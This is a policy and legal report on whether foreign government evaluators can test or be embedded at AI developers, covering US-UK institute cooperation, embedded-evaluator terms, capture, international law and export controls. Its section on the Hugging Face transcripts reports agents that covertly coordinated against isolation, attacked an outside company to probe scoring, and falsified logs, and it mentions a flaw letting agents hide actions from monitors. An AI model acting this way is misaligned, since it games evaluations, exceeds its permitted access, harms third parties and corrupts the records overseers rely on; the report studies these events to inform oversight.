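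The work also depended on early access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that AISI was excluded from pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1 in 2026, so it missed the period before launch when a developer can still change its safeguards.

### The international network

AISI now coordinates a network that works on test methods. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the think tank CEPA, says its ten founding members included Japan, South Korea and France.

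Common methods would help explain differences like those between the British and American cyber scores. Suppose institutes in Tokyo and Ottawa run the same tasks on the same open-weight model and get different results. They can compare their prompts, the number of attempts they allowed and their scoring rules until they find the cause.

Shared software makes such comparisons easier. AISI publishes its testing platform, Inspect, as open-source code, and the American institute used Inspect-based agents for its cyber tests of o1. A government can adopt another country's methods this way without hosting that country's staff.

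In November 2026, Britain and the EU committed to launching a Digital Partnership that "could cover" AI security and safety, according to techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*. The trade association expects it to launch early in 2027. The published wording does not commit either side to joint evaluations or exchanges of evaluators.

### The Technology Prosperity Deal

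On 18 September 2025, the American and British governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, the governments say they intend to advance the partnership between CAISI and AISI. The institutes are to work towards best practices in measurement and standards, improve understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange "talent".

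Under the deal, neither institute has a right to the other's results, and British evaluators have no right to enter American developers. It creates no legal obligations and commits neither government to spend money. Either side can end it by giving notice, and the notice period is 180 days if they cannot agree on a date. It takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a separate trade agreement.

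That condition soon caused trouble, and in December 2025 the United States suspended the deal. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Britain must first make "substantial progress" in trade talks, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. The disputes concerned food standards, online safety rules and digital taxes (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*), and none was about evaluating AI models.

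In February 2026 the US and UK governments tentatively resumed work on their tech deal, starting with nuclear projects, according to a Financial Times report carried by CNA in *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. The Russian state agency РИА Новости, also citing the Financial Times, reported in *СМИ* (2026) that the AI and quantum parts were not advancing. In late October Kirkwood still described the revival as partial. The AI provisions therefore do not appear to be in operation.

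The suspension did not end the institutes' cooperation, which had begun before the deal. The deal's text also leaves existing agreements between the governments unaffected, so the 2024 memorandum did not lapse. But any agreement on placing evaluators would be at risk if it depended on a wider trade deal. A dispute over food standards, for example, could force Britain to withdraw its evaluators from San Francisco.

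### Relying on the host state's tests

The institutes' work suggests that, instead of placing foreign evaluators inside a developer, the host state could test the model itself and pass the results to its partners. For an American model, CAISI would do the testing and send AISI a report. The developer would deal with one government, and no foreign official would need to see its most sensitive material. CAISI could also draw on American security agencies, as it did with o1.

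The 2024 memorandum laid some of the groundwork by providing for information sharing. When the American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST said the institute planned to give the companies feedback "in close collaboration" with AISI. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that the partnership with the US government was "very robust" because of Britain's place in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing network.

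The main weakness is that the host decides what to pass on. CEPA reports that the United States has run a classified benchmarking process since June 2026. The United States could withhold those results from some partners or send only a summary, and it might have good reason to if a result revealed how to attack American systems. A partner that received a short report could not tell whether CAISI had found little or had left something out. Medicines regulators have formal agreements to rely on one another's inspections, but the 2024 memorandum records only an intention to share.

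Even a host country that shares everything can share results only from the tests it chose to run. If Britain had relied on the American cyber tests of o1, it would have learned of a ten-point gain but would not have had its own test results, which gave it reason to doubt that gain. A British government worried about hospitals might also want tests on the software its hospitals use, which CAISI would have little reason to design.

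AISI could send CAISI its own tests to run, and Inspect would make that technically easier. But AISI would have to reveal private tasks it may prefer to keep secret, and it would still depend on CAISI to return the full records. An AISI evaluator on exchange at CAISI could watch the tests and question the people running them, so she would know what the report had left out. She would need American permission to share that with AISI.

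## What do evaluators already embedded in AI companies get to see?

Private organisations already have staff working inside American developers. The terms of those placements give some idea of what a company might offer the official in London.

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their laboratories, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. He said evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged on 12 September to match the proposal and give evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

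The companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its talks, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

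### Anthropic's arrangements

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

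Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the hidden material.

For a review of Anthropic's sabotage risks in October 2025, METR relied on unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. A reviewer in that position has to know what to ask for, whereas an embedded team with access to internal systems is more likely to find a document that nobody thought to mention. The exclusion of model architecture may still matter. An evaluator can study what training rewarded without knowing the network's design, but might need to know the design to judge whether a model can reason in ways that its written chain of thought does not show.

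METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on those terms. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

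In September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. The planned work includes model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Anthropic funds the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. When Anthropic announced the partnership, it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report.

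### OpenAI's four agreements

IT Pro reports that OpenAI linked the four agreements it signed in November to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord gives no clear instructions for these assessments, so each company can negotiate its own terms.

Each evaluator receives only what its task requires. The table summarises the terms. Most come from statements by OpenAI and the evaluators, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

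| Evaluator | Subject | Main materials | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems | Two public reports, after redaction |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | Public findings, after redaction |
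| Transluce (six weeks) | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

Two of the evaluators may see more later. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027. It would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a broader study of monitoring but have not settled its scope.

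Under rules Apollo has published, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's team can interview. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports.

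Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo verifies it independently. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a grading program rewarded deception for two weeks before anyone noticed. Apollo could look for the fault in the training records and publish what it found. If the records were inconclusive, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

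This rule protects OpenAI from rumour and honest mistakes. It also gives the company control over facts that exist only in people's memories, such as whether a manager read a warning before approving a release.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions. That improves on a trial in July and August 2026, in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. The researchers worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they gave the company a 61-page report, published only a broad summary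 and could not independently disclose redactions. Despite these restrictions, they used internal code and documentation to find a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

### The dispute over employee-like access

Critics say the November agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to have permission to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

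Some of the criticism comes from people who saw the negotiations. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, wrote that he had watched auditors bargain over small improvements in access and could not understand why they had to, given Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, another of the three, had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators studying the Hugging Face attack. He called the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Both men are in dispute with their former employer, but the published terms support their main point.

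OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to meet employees not on the approved list and request a company statement about something they learned informally.

In October, METR proposed a standard under which evaluators would get access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to this standard, but OpenAI's does not. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The assessment could still be detailed, because METR will have training records that outside evaluators rarely see.

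### What the Hugging Face transcripts revealed

The July attack on Hugging Face is an example of what internal records can add. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

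The agents all installed software from the same internal repository. Some noticed traces of the others there, and they began using it as a message board. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

The researchers had roughly 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought, which showed why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag by cheating. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers.

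Outside testers would probably have missed this. A tester who gave the same model a single ExploitGym task would have seen one agent, but the attack depended on hundreds of agents sharing OpenAI's infrastructure. Hugging Face could study the break-in from its own side, but it had no access to the agents' reasoning.

The agents had also tampered with transcripts. They found a way to make one command appear as another, and about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained small falsifications. An evaluator who receives a developer's logs therefore needs to know how the developer recorded them and whether its models could have altered them.

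Returning to the office helped the researchers. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit, then invited them back twice. On the second visit they asked how OpenAI had put together its datasets, and for the third OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in the agents' project, was an agent's name. They might have cleared this up by video call, so the episode is better evidence for continuing access to records and staff than for working on site.

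Even with this access, the researchers could not explain where the behaviour came from. Earlier incidents in training were out of scope, and six days was a short time to review so much material. The researchers delegated much of the reading to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt described the agents' analysis as often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation, including a search for causes in training, could take weeks or months.

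The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published version.

### Capture and funding

An evaluator who works closely with a company may come to protect the company's interests, a problem known as capture. Money is one cause. Accenture has an especially clear conflict of interest because it earns money both from Anthropic's products and from evaluating them. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. A harsh report from Faculty could endanger that business.

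According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. Accenture would struggle to meet that standard. RBC-Ukraine describes a letter, possibly the same one, in which more than 200 signatories also ask for broad access to models and protection for auditors against retaliation by the companies.

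OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the company down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire's work resembles a contractor's because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

METR takes no payment for risk assessments but accepts free access to models, according to its *Featured Research*. In the Hugging Face investigation, it used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits. Outside funding lets METR work without payment, with commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

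METR refuses payment from the companies but still depends on them for access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

A government evaluator would have the same problem. Taxpayers would pay her salary, and she could avoid commercial ties, but AISI has no power to enter a developer's offices. If the company could end her placement at will, she would have a reason to soften her criticism, and she might also hope to work there one day.

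Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators keep examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that the comparison exposes a weakness, because regulators assign whole teams of resident examiners to large banks and rotate them. He argued that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. Rotation makes regulatory capture less likely, but it requires more staff. Teams of six at three developers would take up almost a fifth of AISI's workforce even without rotation.

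### When the evaluator is a foreign official

The private schemes mainly regulate what evaluators publish. A foreign government evaluator's most important reader is her own government, which can act on a confidential report. Under Apollo's rules she could not publish an engineer's unconfirmed account, but her government would also want to know whether she could share it with a minister.

The June 2026 breach of an Australian government health website shows how quickly a promise of confidentiality could conflict with an evaluator's duties to her home country. Suppose an Australian evaluator at OpenAI had read the agent's transcript that week. A METR researcher could have agreed to report the breach to OpenAI and leave the company to notify the victim, but the Australian could hardly have stayed silent while her own government's systems were exposed. OpenAI would also have known that anything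 she saw might reach her government the same day.

Employees might also be more guarded with an evaluator from a foreign government. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration, and Mowshowitz warns that this could make others reluctant to talk. An engineer who is nervous about speaking to METR has more reason to be nervous about speaking to a foreign government.

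The proposed ban on working at two developers at once would also be harder to apply. AISI could assign different people to Anthropic and OpenAI, but both teams would report to the same institute. Each company would need to trust AISI to keep the teams' findings separate, even though comparing developers is a main reason for a government to want evaluators at several of them.

The official would also have tests to keep secret from the developer. METR's staff use company hardware, and if she did too, the developer could see any test she ran on it. AISI keeps some of its test questions private, and a company that knew them could train its model to pass. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers have described a remote arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They say this will matter most for cybersecurity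 tests and government evaluators. For secret tests, a secure remote connection could therefore serve a government better than a desk in the developer's office.

Her nationality could end the placement regardless of the company's wishes. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the Commerce Department's June restrictions cut off all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. It also cites reports that Anthropic had embedded half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. The American government would have reason to keep a foreign official away from their work.

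### What developers have said about government staff

No developer has publicly offered to host a foreign government's evaluators. The closest statements are about testing. In September 2025, when describing its work with CAISI and AISI, OpenAI wrote that frontier AI development "must happen in close collaboration with allied governments", a term that includes Britain but would exclude many other states.

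In June 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing and a government agency, like the US Federal Aviation Administration, that could block dangerous models, according to The Decoder. But aviation regulators and bank examiners normally work for the state that supervises the company, so accepting American inspectors would not commit Anthropic to accepting British ones.

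In a statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic urged governments to facilitate the measurement of serious risks "for developers building in their countries". Read literally, that makes the United States responsible for facilitating it at Anthropic. But the company has also worked with AISI, so the wording is not a refusal to work with other governments. If Britain asked to place staff in San Francisco, it could cite that cooperation, but not a published policy.

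## Does international law let a state send evaluators into a company abroad?

A state may not carry out official acts on another state's territory without that state's permission. If British evaluators entered an American developer as investigators, Britain would need consent from the United States as well as from the company. It is less clear whether this rule covers an evaluator who comes at the developer's invitation and has no power to compel anyone.

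### Making rules and enforcing them

A state's laws can apply to people and companies abroad, as the EU AI Act does to American developers. But enforcement jurisdiction, a state's power to carry out official acts such as arrests, searches and inspections, normally ends at its borders.

The classic authority is the 1927 *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested the French officer who had been on watch, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France argued that only French courts could try him. The Permanent Court rejected that argument by the casting vote of its president.

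The 1927 Lotus judgment gives states wide freedom to apply their own laws, in their own courts, to events abroad, so Turkey could prosecute a French officer over a collision at sea. But a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty allows it.

One of the court's examples comes close to an evaluator's work. After a ship collides with a foreign one, a nearby warship from the first ship's country sends an officer aboard the foreign ship "to make investigations or to take evidence". The court considered this plainly unlawful, so gathering facts can break the rule even when the officer arrests nobody and seizes nothing. Turkish police did hold an enquiry on board the *Lotus*, but only after it had arrived in Turkey. The example is a limited guide to placement because the court did not consider what would happen if the foreign captain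 had invited the officer aboard.

### What counts as the host state's consent

A host state can lift the prohibition by consenting. Article 20 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility, written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, provides that a state that consents to an act cannot complain that the act wronged it, as long as the consent was valid and the act stayed within the limits of that consent. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as a statement of customary law. The commission's commentary gives official investigations on another state's territory as an everyday example of conduct that needs such consent.

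Consent is valid only if the host state gives it freely and actually expresses it. The sending state cannot presume that the host would have agreed if asked. The person who consents must also have the authority to do so, and who has that authority depends on the act. An email from CAISI welcoming British evaluators might not be enough if only the State Department could approve a long posting.

The United Nations commentary records a case of implied consent. British authorities arrested a man named Savarkar on French territory with the help of a French gendarme, and in 1911 an arbitral tribunal found that France had consented through the gendarme's conduct. By the same reasoning, if CAISI staff worked beside British evaluators at a developer, Britain could argue that the United States had consented to the evaluators' presence. But Britain would be unwise to rely on that argument for a placement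 lasting months, because American officials could dispute it at any time.

Consent also covers only the agreed time and purpose. In the commission's example, consent to foreign troops staying for a fixed period does not make a longer stay lawful. Similarly, if the United States approved three months of cyber tests, its consent would not cover a fourth month or interviews about why managers released a model. A smaller breach, such as a visiting force's failure to pay its rent, is still wrongful but does not turn the force into an army of occupation.

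Each state can consent only on its own behalf. If British evaluators based in California also wanted to inspect the developer's data centre in Norway, Britain would have to ask Norway for its consent.

### If the developer invites the officials

A developer cannot consent on the host state's behalf. Article 20 concerns only consent by states, and a company's agreement has effect in international law only where a specific rule provides for it, as the rules on investment arbitration do. But the host state's consent is needed only if the evaluator's work would otherwise infringe that state's rights. If voluntary testing is not an exercise of public power, it does not need the host state's consent.

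There is a good argument that a state's evaluators do not exercise public power when they work inside a company abroad. AISI cannot compel a developer to do anything, and its evaluators have to leave if the company asks them to. METR's staff do similar work inside Anthropic, and they clearly exercise no public power. Governments also do many ordinary things abroad, such as renting offices and buying software, that no one treats as acts of authority. On this view, a British official who runs tests under an agreement with OpenAI is acting much as a private evaluator would, even though the government pays her salary.

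American practice gives this argument some support. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 1782(b), leaves anyone in the United States free to provide testimony or documents voluntarily for a case before a foreign tribunal. Under the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, which covers civil and commercial cases, the United States allows foreign consuls and court-appointed commissioners to take voluntary evidence there without prior permission. Foreign officials also deal directly with technology companies. Denmark sent a "tech ambassador" to Silicon Valley in 2017, and EU officials met Anthropic's leaders in San Francisco during the talks over Mythos.

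However, these examples involve conversations or evidence for court cases. American tolerance of them does not prove that the United States would tolerate a team that spends months examining a company's models and records.

The opposing argument is that finding facts for a government is a public function, even when everyone cooperates. The US Department of Justice's *Authority of the Federal Bureau of Investigation To Override International Law* (1989) quotes the jurist Ian Brownlie, who wrote that a state needs a treaty or other consent before conducting police or tax investigations on another's territory. It also cites incidents in which American authorities asked for and received a host country's permission to examine records and interview people. These incidents are weaker evidence than they appear, because the people were in foreign custody and the Americans could not have reached them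 without permission anyway.

The same opinion shows that states do not always ask for consent. American agents often travel abroad to investigate or to meet informants, and the department's lawyers wrote that "formal consent cannot always be obtained". They acknowledged that other states might see even this routine work as an encroachment on their sovereignty, but concluded that American law allowed the FBI to act even when it broke international law. The opinion is therefore poor evidence that international law permits such visits, since the lawyers were defending a power to override it.

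Another practical reason to require the host state's consent is that a developer and its government have different interests. Anthropic has reportedly embedded engineers with the US National Security Agency, and its managers might be willing to show a British evaluator something that the agency would not. If a company's invitation were always enough, the company could waive a protection that exists for the state's benefit.

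A developer's invitation may also be less voluntary than it looks. Suppose the EU's AI Office asks an American developer for an informal visit. The developer may agree because it knows the office can follow a refusal with a formal demand and eventually a fine. The visit would then rest partly on the office's public powers, even if nobody had mentioned them.

Whether a state needs consent to send evaluators abroad probably depends on what they can do and why they have come. AI Office staff who gather evidence for a possible fine are conducting an official investigation and need the US government's consent. AISI can reasonably argue that it doesn't need that consent to run a short set of tests at a developer's invitation, because it has no powers over the developer and the results lead to no penalty. That argument is weaker if its evaluators stay for months, question employees and report to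 ministers who could act against the company. No international court appears to have decided such a case.

Britain would have little reason to rely on the uncertainty. Its evaluators would need American visas anyway, and written consent from the United States would protect them from a later dispute about what they were doing there. If the United States refused, the developer would probably withdraw its invitation, since it has far more to lose from a conflict with its own government than from disappointing a foreign one.

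### How host states protect the rule at home

An evaluator who breaks no rule of international law could still commit a crime under the host state's law. Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code forbids anyone to carry out acts that are the responsibility of a public authority on behalf of a foreign state on Swiss territory without permission from the Swiss authorities. The penalty is a fine or up to three years in prison. The company's consent is no defence, because the offence protects Swiss sovereignty.

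Article 271 can also apply to people who volunteer information. In 2021 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of an asset management firm who had given client files to the US Justice Department, hoping to spare the firm from prosecution. The court reasoned that he was not free to hand over information about his clients, which American authorities should have obtained through official channels. This reasoning seems to leave a company freer to share its own records. Google and Anthropic both have research offices in Zurich, and a foreign evaluator who wanted to question staff or examine customers' conversations there would be wise to get Swiss permission.

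American law mainly requires disclosure. Under 18 U.S.C. 951, anyone acting in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control must notify the Attorney General beforehand or risk up to ten years in prison. The statute exempts accredited diplomats and consular officers, and officials whom their government openly acknowledges and sponsors. An AISI evaluator whose posting Britain had announced would have a good claim to be exempt. But Justice Department regulations define open acknowledgement partly by whether an American agency has authorised the visit, so the exemption might still depend on American cooperation.

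The exemption for officials' support staff excludes American citizens, and AISI planned to recruit in the Bay Area. An American it hired there as an assistant might have to notify the Attorney General, even if the British scientist on the same team did not. A private firm testing models for AISI might avoid the duty through a separate exemption for legal commercial transactions.

France and China have laws that restrict what a company may disclose. The French blocking statute of 1968, extended in 1980, forbids French companies to give foreign public authorities economic or technical information that could harm France's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. It also forbids anyone to request or supply such information as evidence for foreign legal or administrative proceedings, except through treaty channels. An individual who breaks the law risks six months in prison and a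 fine of €18,000. If AISI wanted to examine an unreleased model at Mistral, the Paris developer, the company would have to consider whether the ban covered the model's technical details, and it could ask a service of the economy ministry for an opinion.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China from giving foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies any data stored in the country without official approval. Fines can reach 5 million yuan in serious cases. AISI could argue that it is neither kind of body, because it doesn't investigate offences or impose penalties. The EU's AI Office would find that harder to argue, because it enforces a statute. DeepSeek would take a considerable risk by accepting either argument without asking the Chinese authorities, because they would decide what the article means.

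These laws could stop a placement even if the developer wanted it. They also provide a way to authorise one, because each lets the host state approve the work, or at least learn of it, in advance.

### Limits in the sending state's own law

British courts start from the presumption that Parliament does not intend its statutes to apply abroad. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021) shows how this presumption can restrict a British agency. The Serious Fraud Office, which investigates major financial crime, wanted documents that KBR, an American engineering company, held in the United States. It insisted that company officers attend a meeting in London in July 2017. When they said KBR's board needed time to consider the request, an official handed the general counsel a notice requiring KBR to produce the documents or face criminal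 penalties.

The High Court upheld the notice because KBR had a "sufficient connection" with Britain, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed it. The presumption rests partly on international law, since one state should not infringe another's sovereignty, and partly on comity, the respect that states show one another without a strict legal duty. KBR therefore did not have to prove that the notice violated international law.

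Britain and the United States already had a system of mutual legal assistance, under which one state asks another to gather evidence for it. Mondaq's *R KBR Inc v SFO* quotes Lord Lloyd-Jones, who wrote the judgment, as calling it "inherently improbable" that Parliament had also meant to let the Serious Fraud Office demand evidence abroad on its own authority.

The ruling may not protect the largest AI developers. KBR had never carried on business in Britain, and the court said it was not ruling on foreign companies that do. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in London. Both sides also agreed that a British company could have received a notice for documents it held abroad. This matters for Google DeepMind, which is a British company.

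The Court of Appeal later read a different statute more broadly. Britain's competition authority had asked the German carmakers BMW and Volkswagen for information under compulsion, and the court found no implied territorial limit on the authority's power to demand it, according to Brick Court Chambers. Solicitors Journal's *Securing evidence from overseas* explains that the penalties for not complying were civil rather than criminal and that competition cases had no statutory system of mutual legal assistance.

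If Parliament puts AISI on a statutory footing, these cases suggest the Act should say clearly whether the institute may demand information from companies abroad. Even a clear power to do so would not authorise a visit to San Francisco. Both disputes were about written demands, and an Act of Parliament cannot give consent on the American government's behalf.

### Diplomat, consul, special envoy or visitor

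An evaluator's legal status determines whether the host state can arrest her and how easily it can remove her, but it gives her no right to enter a developer's building.

| Status | Protection from arrest and lawsuits | How the host can end the stay |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomat at the embassy | No arrest or criminal prosecution; immunity from most civil suits | Declare her *persona non grata* (unwelcome) at any time, without giving reasons |
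| Consular officer | Arrest before trial only for a grave crime and on a judge's order; immunity for consular work | The same power |
| Member of a special mission | No arrest or criminal prosecution during the mission | Withdraw consent to the mission or to her role |
| Official visitor | At most, immunity for official acts, which the host may dispute | Cancel her visa or deport her under immigration law |

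Diplomatic status would cover part of an evaluator's work. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a diplomat may use lawful means to learn about conditions in the host state and report on them to her government. An embassy's technology attaché can therefore visit developers and report what they tell her. But she must obey local law, and the host state would probably object if it learned that she was inspecting them.

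If a British evaluator with diplomatic immunity took a developer's trade secrets to London, the company could probably not sue her in California unless Britain waived her immunity. A developer might therefore admit a diplomat only if Britain agreed in advance to waive immunity for breaches of confidentiality. The developer could more easily enforce a contract against an evaluator who came as an ordinary visitor, though Britain might still claim that she had acted officially and that American courts had no jurisdiction over her.

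Britain could post evaluators to its existing consulate in San Francisco, close to the developers. The 1963 convention on consular relations lets consuls report on scientific developments, but testing an unreleased model goes beyond reporting, and a court might decide that it was not consular work. The evaluator would then lose her immunity for it.

A special mission is a temporary delegation that one state sends to deal with another, with the host's consent. Few states have joined the 1969 convention on such missions, and neither Britain nor the United States has. But England's Court of Appeal held in 2018 that customary law protects members of a special mission from arrest and prosecution. This status would suit a joint project in which British evaluators worked with CAISI at a developer, but would be a poor fit for a private arrangement with Anthropic, because the mission's task has to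 concern the host government.

For most evaluators, the realistic choice is to travel as officials. The United States generally requires foreign officials on government business to hold an A visa, whatever their purpose, so the State Department would know why they were coming. If the application described the placement fully, Britain could cite the visa as evidence of American consent. A visa that mentioned only "meetings" would be much weaker evidence, because consent covers only what the host has agreed to.

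### Testing from home

If a British official tests an American developer's model over the internet from London, she exercises no power in person in the United States. The developer's computers answer her prompts under an agreement that the company can end by closing her account. This is close to an ordinary commercial service, so the argument that no official act takes place abroad is stronger than it is for a visit.

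The evaluator's physical location does not fully settle the question, because her commands make computers in the United States do work for a foreign government. If location were all that mattered, a state could freely search foreign servers as long as its officials stayed in their own country, which most states would call an intrusion. AISI's case differs mainly because the company has agreed.

Article 32(b) of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which Britain and the United States have both joined, lets a state obtain computer data stored in another member state without that state's authorisation if someone with lawful authority to disclose the data consents. The provision concerns criminal investigations, so it does not directly cover safety tests. Still, it would be odd if a company's consent were enough for police seeking evidence but not for a research institute testing whether a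 model can design a virus. Russia has refused to join the convention, partly because it regards this provision as a threat to sovereignty, and China has not joined either. The treaty is therefore a better guide to relations between Britain and the United States than to general international law.

The American response to AISI's work is consistent with this. No published account of the White House's request to hold models back from the institute mentions a complaint that British testing violated American sovereignty. But the 2024 memorandum provided for cooperation on testing, so the United States may not have complained because it had consented, rather than because it thought its consent was unnecessary.

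Other kinds of remote work are easier or harder to justify. When AISI downloads DeepSeek's published weights and runs them on computers in Britain, it acts only at home and needs nobody's permission under international law. A video interview with an engineer in San Francisco is more like taking evidence there, especially if the questions concern possible wrongdoing. The case for requiring the host state's consent would be strongest if evaluators broke into a developer's servers to obtain a model it had refused to share, because they would not have the company's consent.

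## Can export controls keep a foreign evaluator out?

American export controls can bar a foreign evaluator from a model even when the developer wants to give her access. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two newest models, including the company's own foreign staff in San Francisco. Lawyers doubt that the department had this power, but Anthropic obeyed within hours. The department withdrew the controls 18 days later, a week after one of Anthropic's customers challenged them in court.

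### Exports that never leave the country

The Export Administration Regulations cover civilian goods, software and technical information, including those that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the regulations. An export usually means sending an item out of the United States, and a re-export means sending it on from one foreign country to another.

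Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that when a company in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person, the regulations treat this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export, and it happens even though nothing crosses a border. For example, an engineer in San Francisco who shows unpublished code to a British visitor has exported it to Britain under these rules.

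The rule would affect members of the same AISI team differently. American citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons, so an American hired by AISI in California could read the code without causing a deemed export. Sending the code to her colleagues in London would still be an ordinary export. A Chinese citizen working for AISI on a temporary British visa would count as Chinese, and the developer might need a licence for him that it did not need for his British colleagues.

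Many exports need no licence. Whether one is required depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and what they will do with it. A developer that wants to admit a foreign evaluator therefore has to ask whether it would be exporting anything to her and, if so, whether that export needs a licence.

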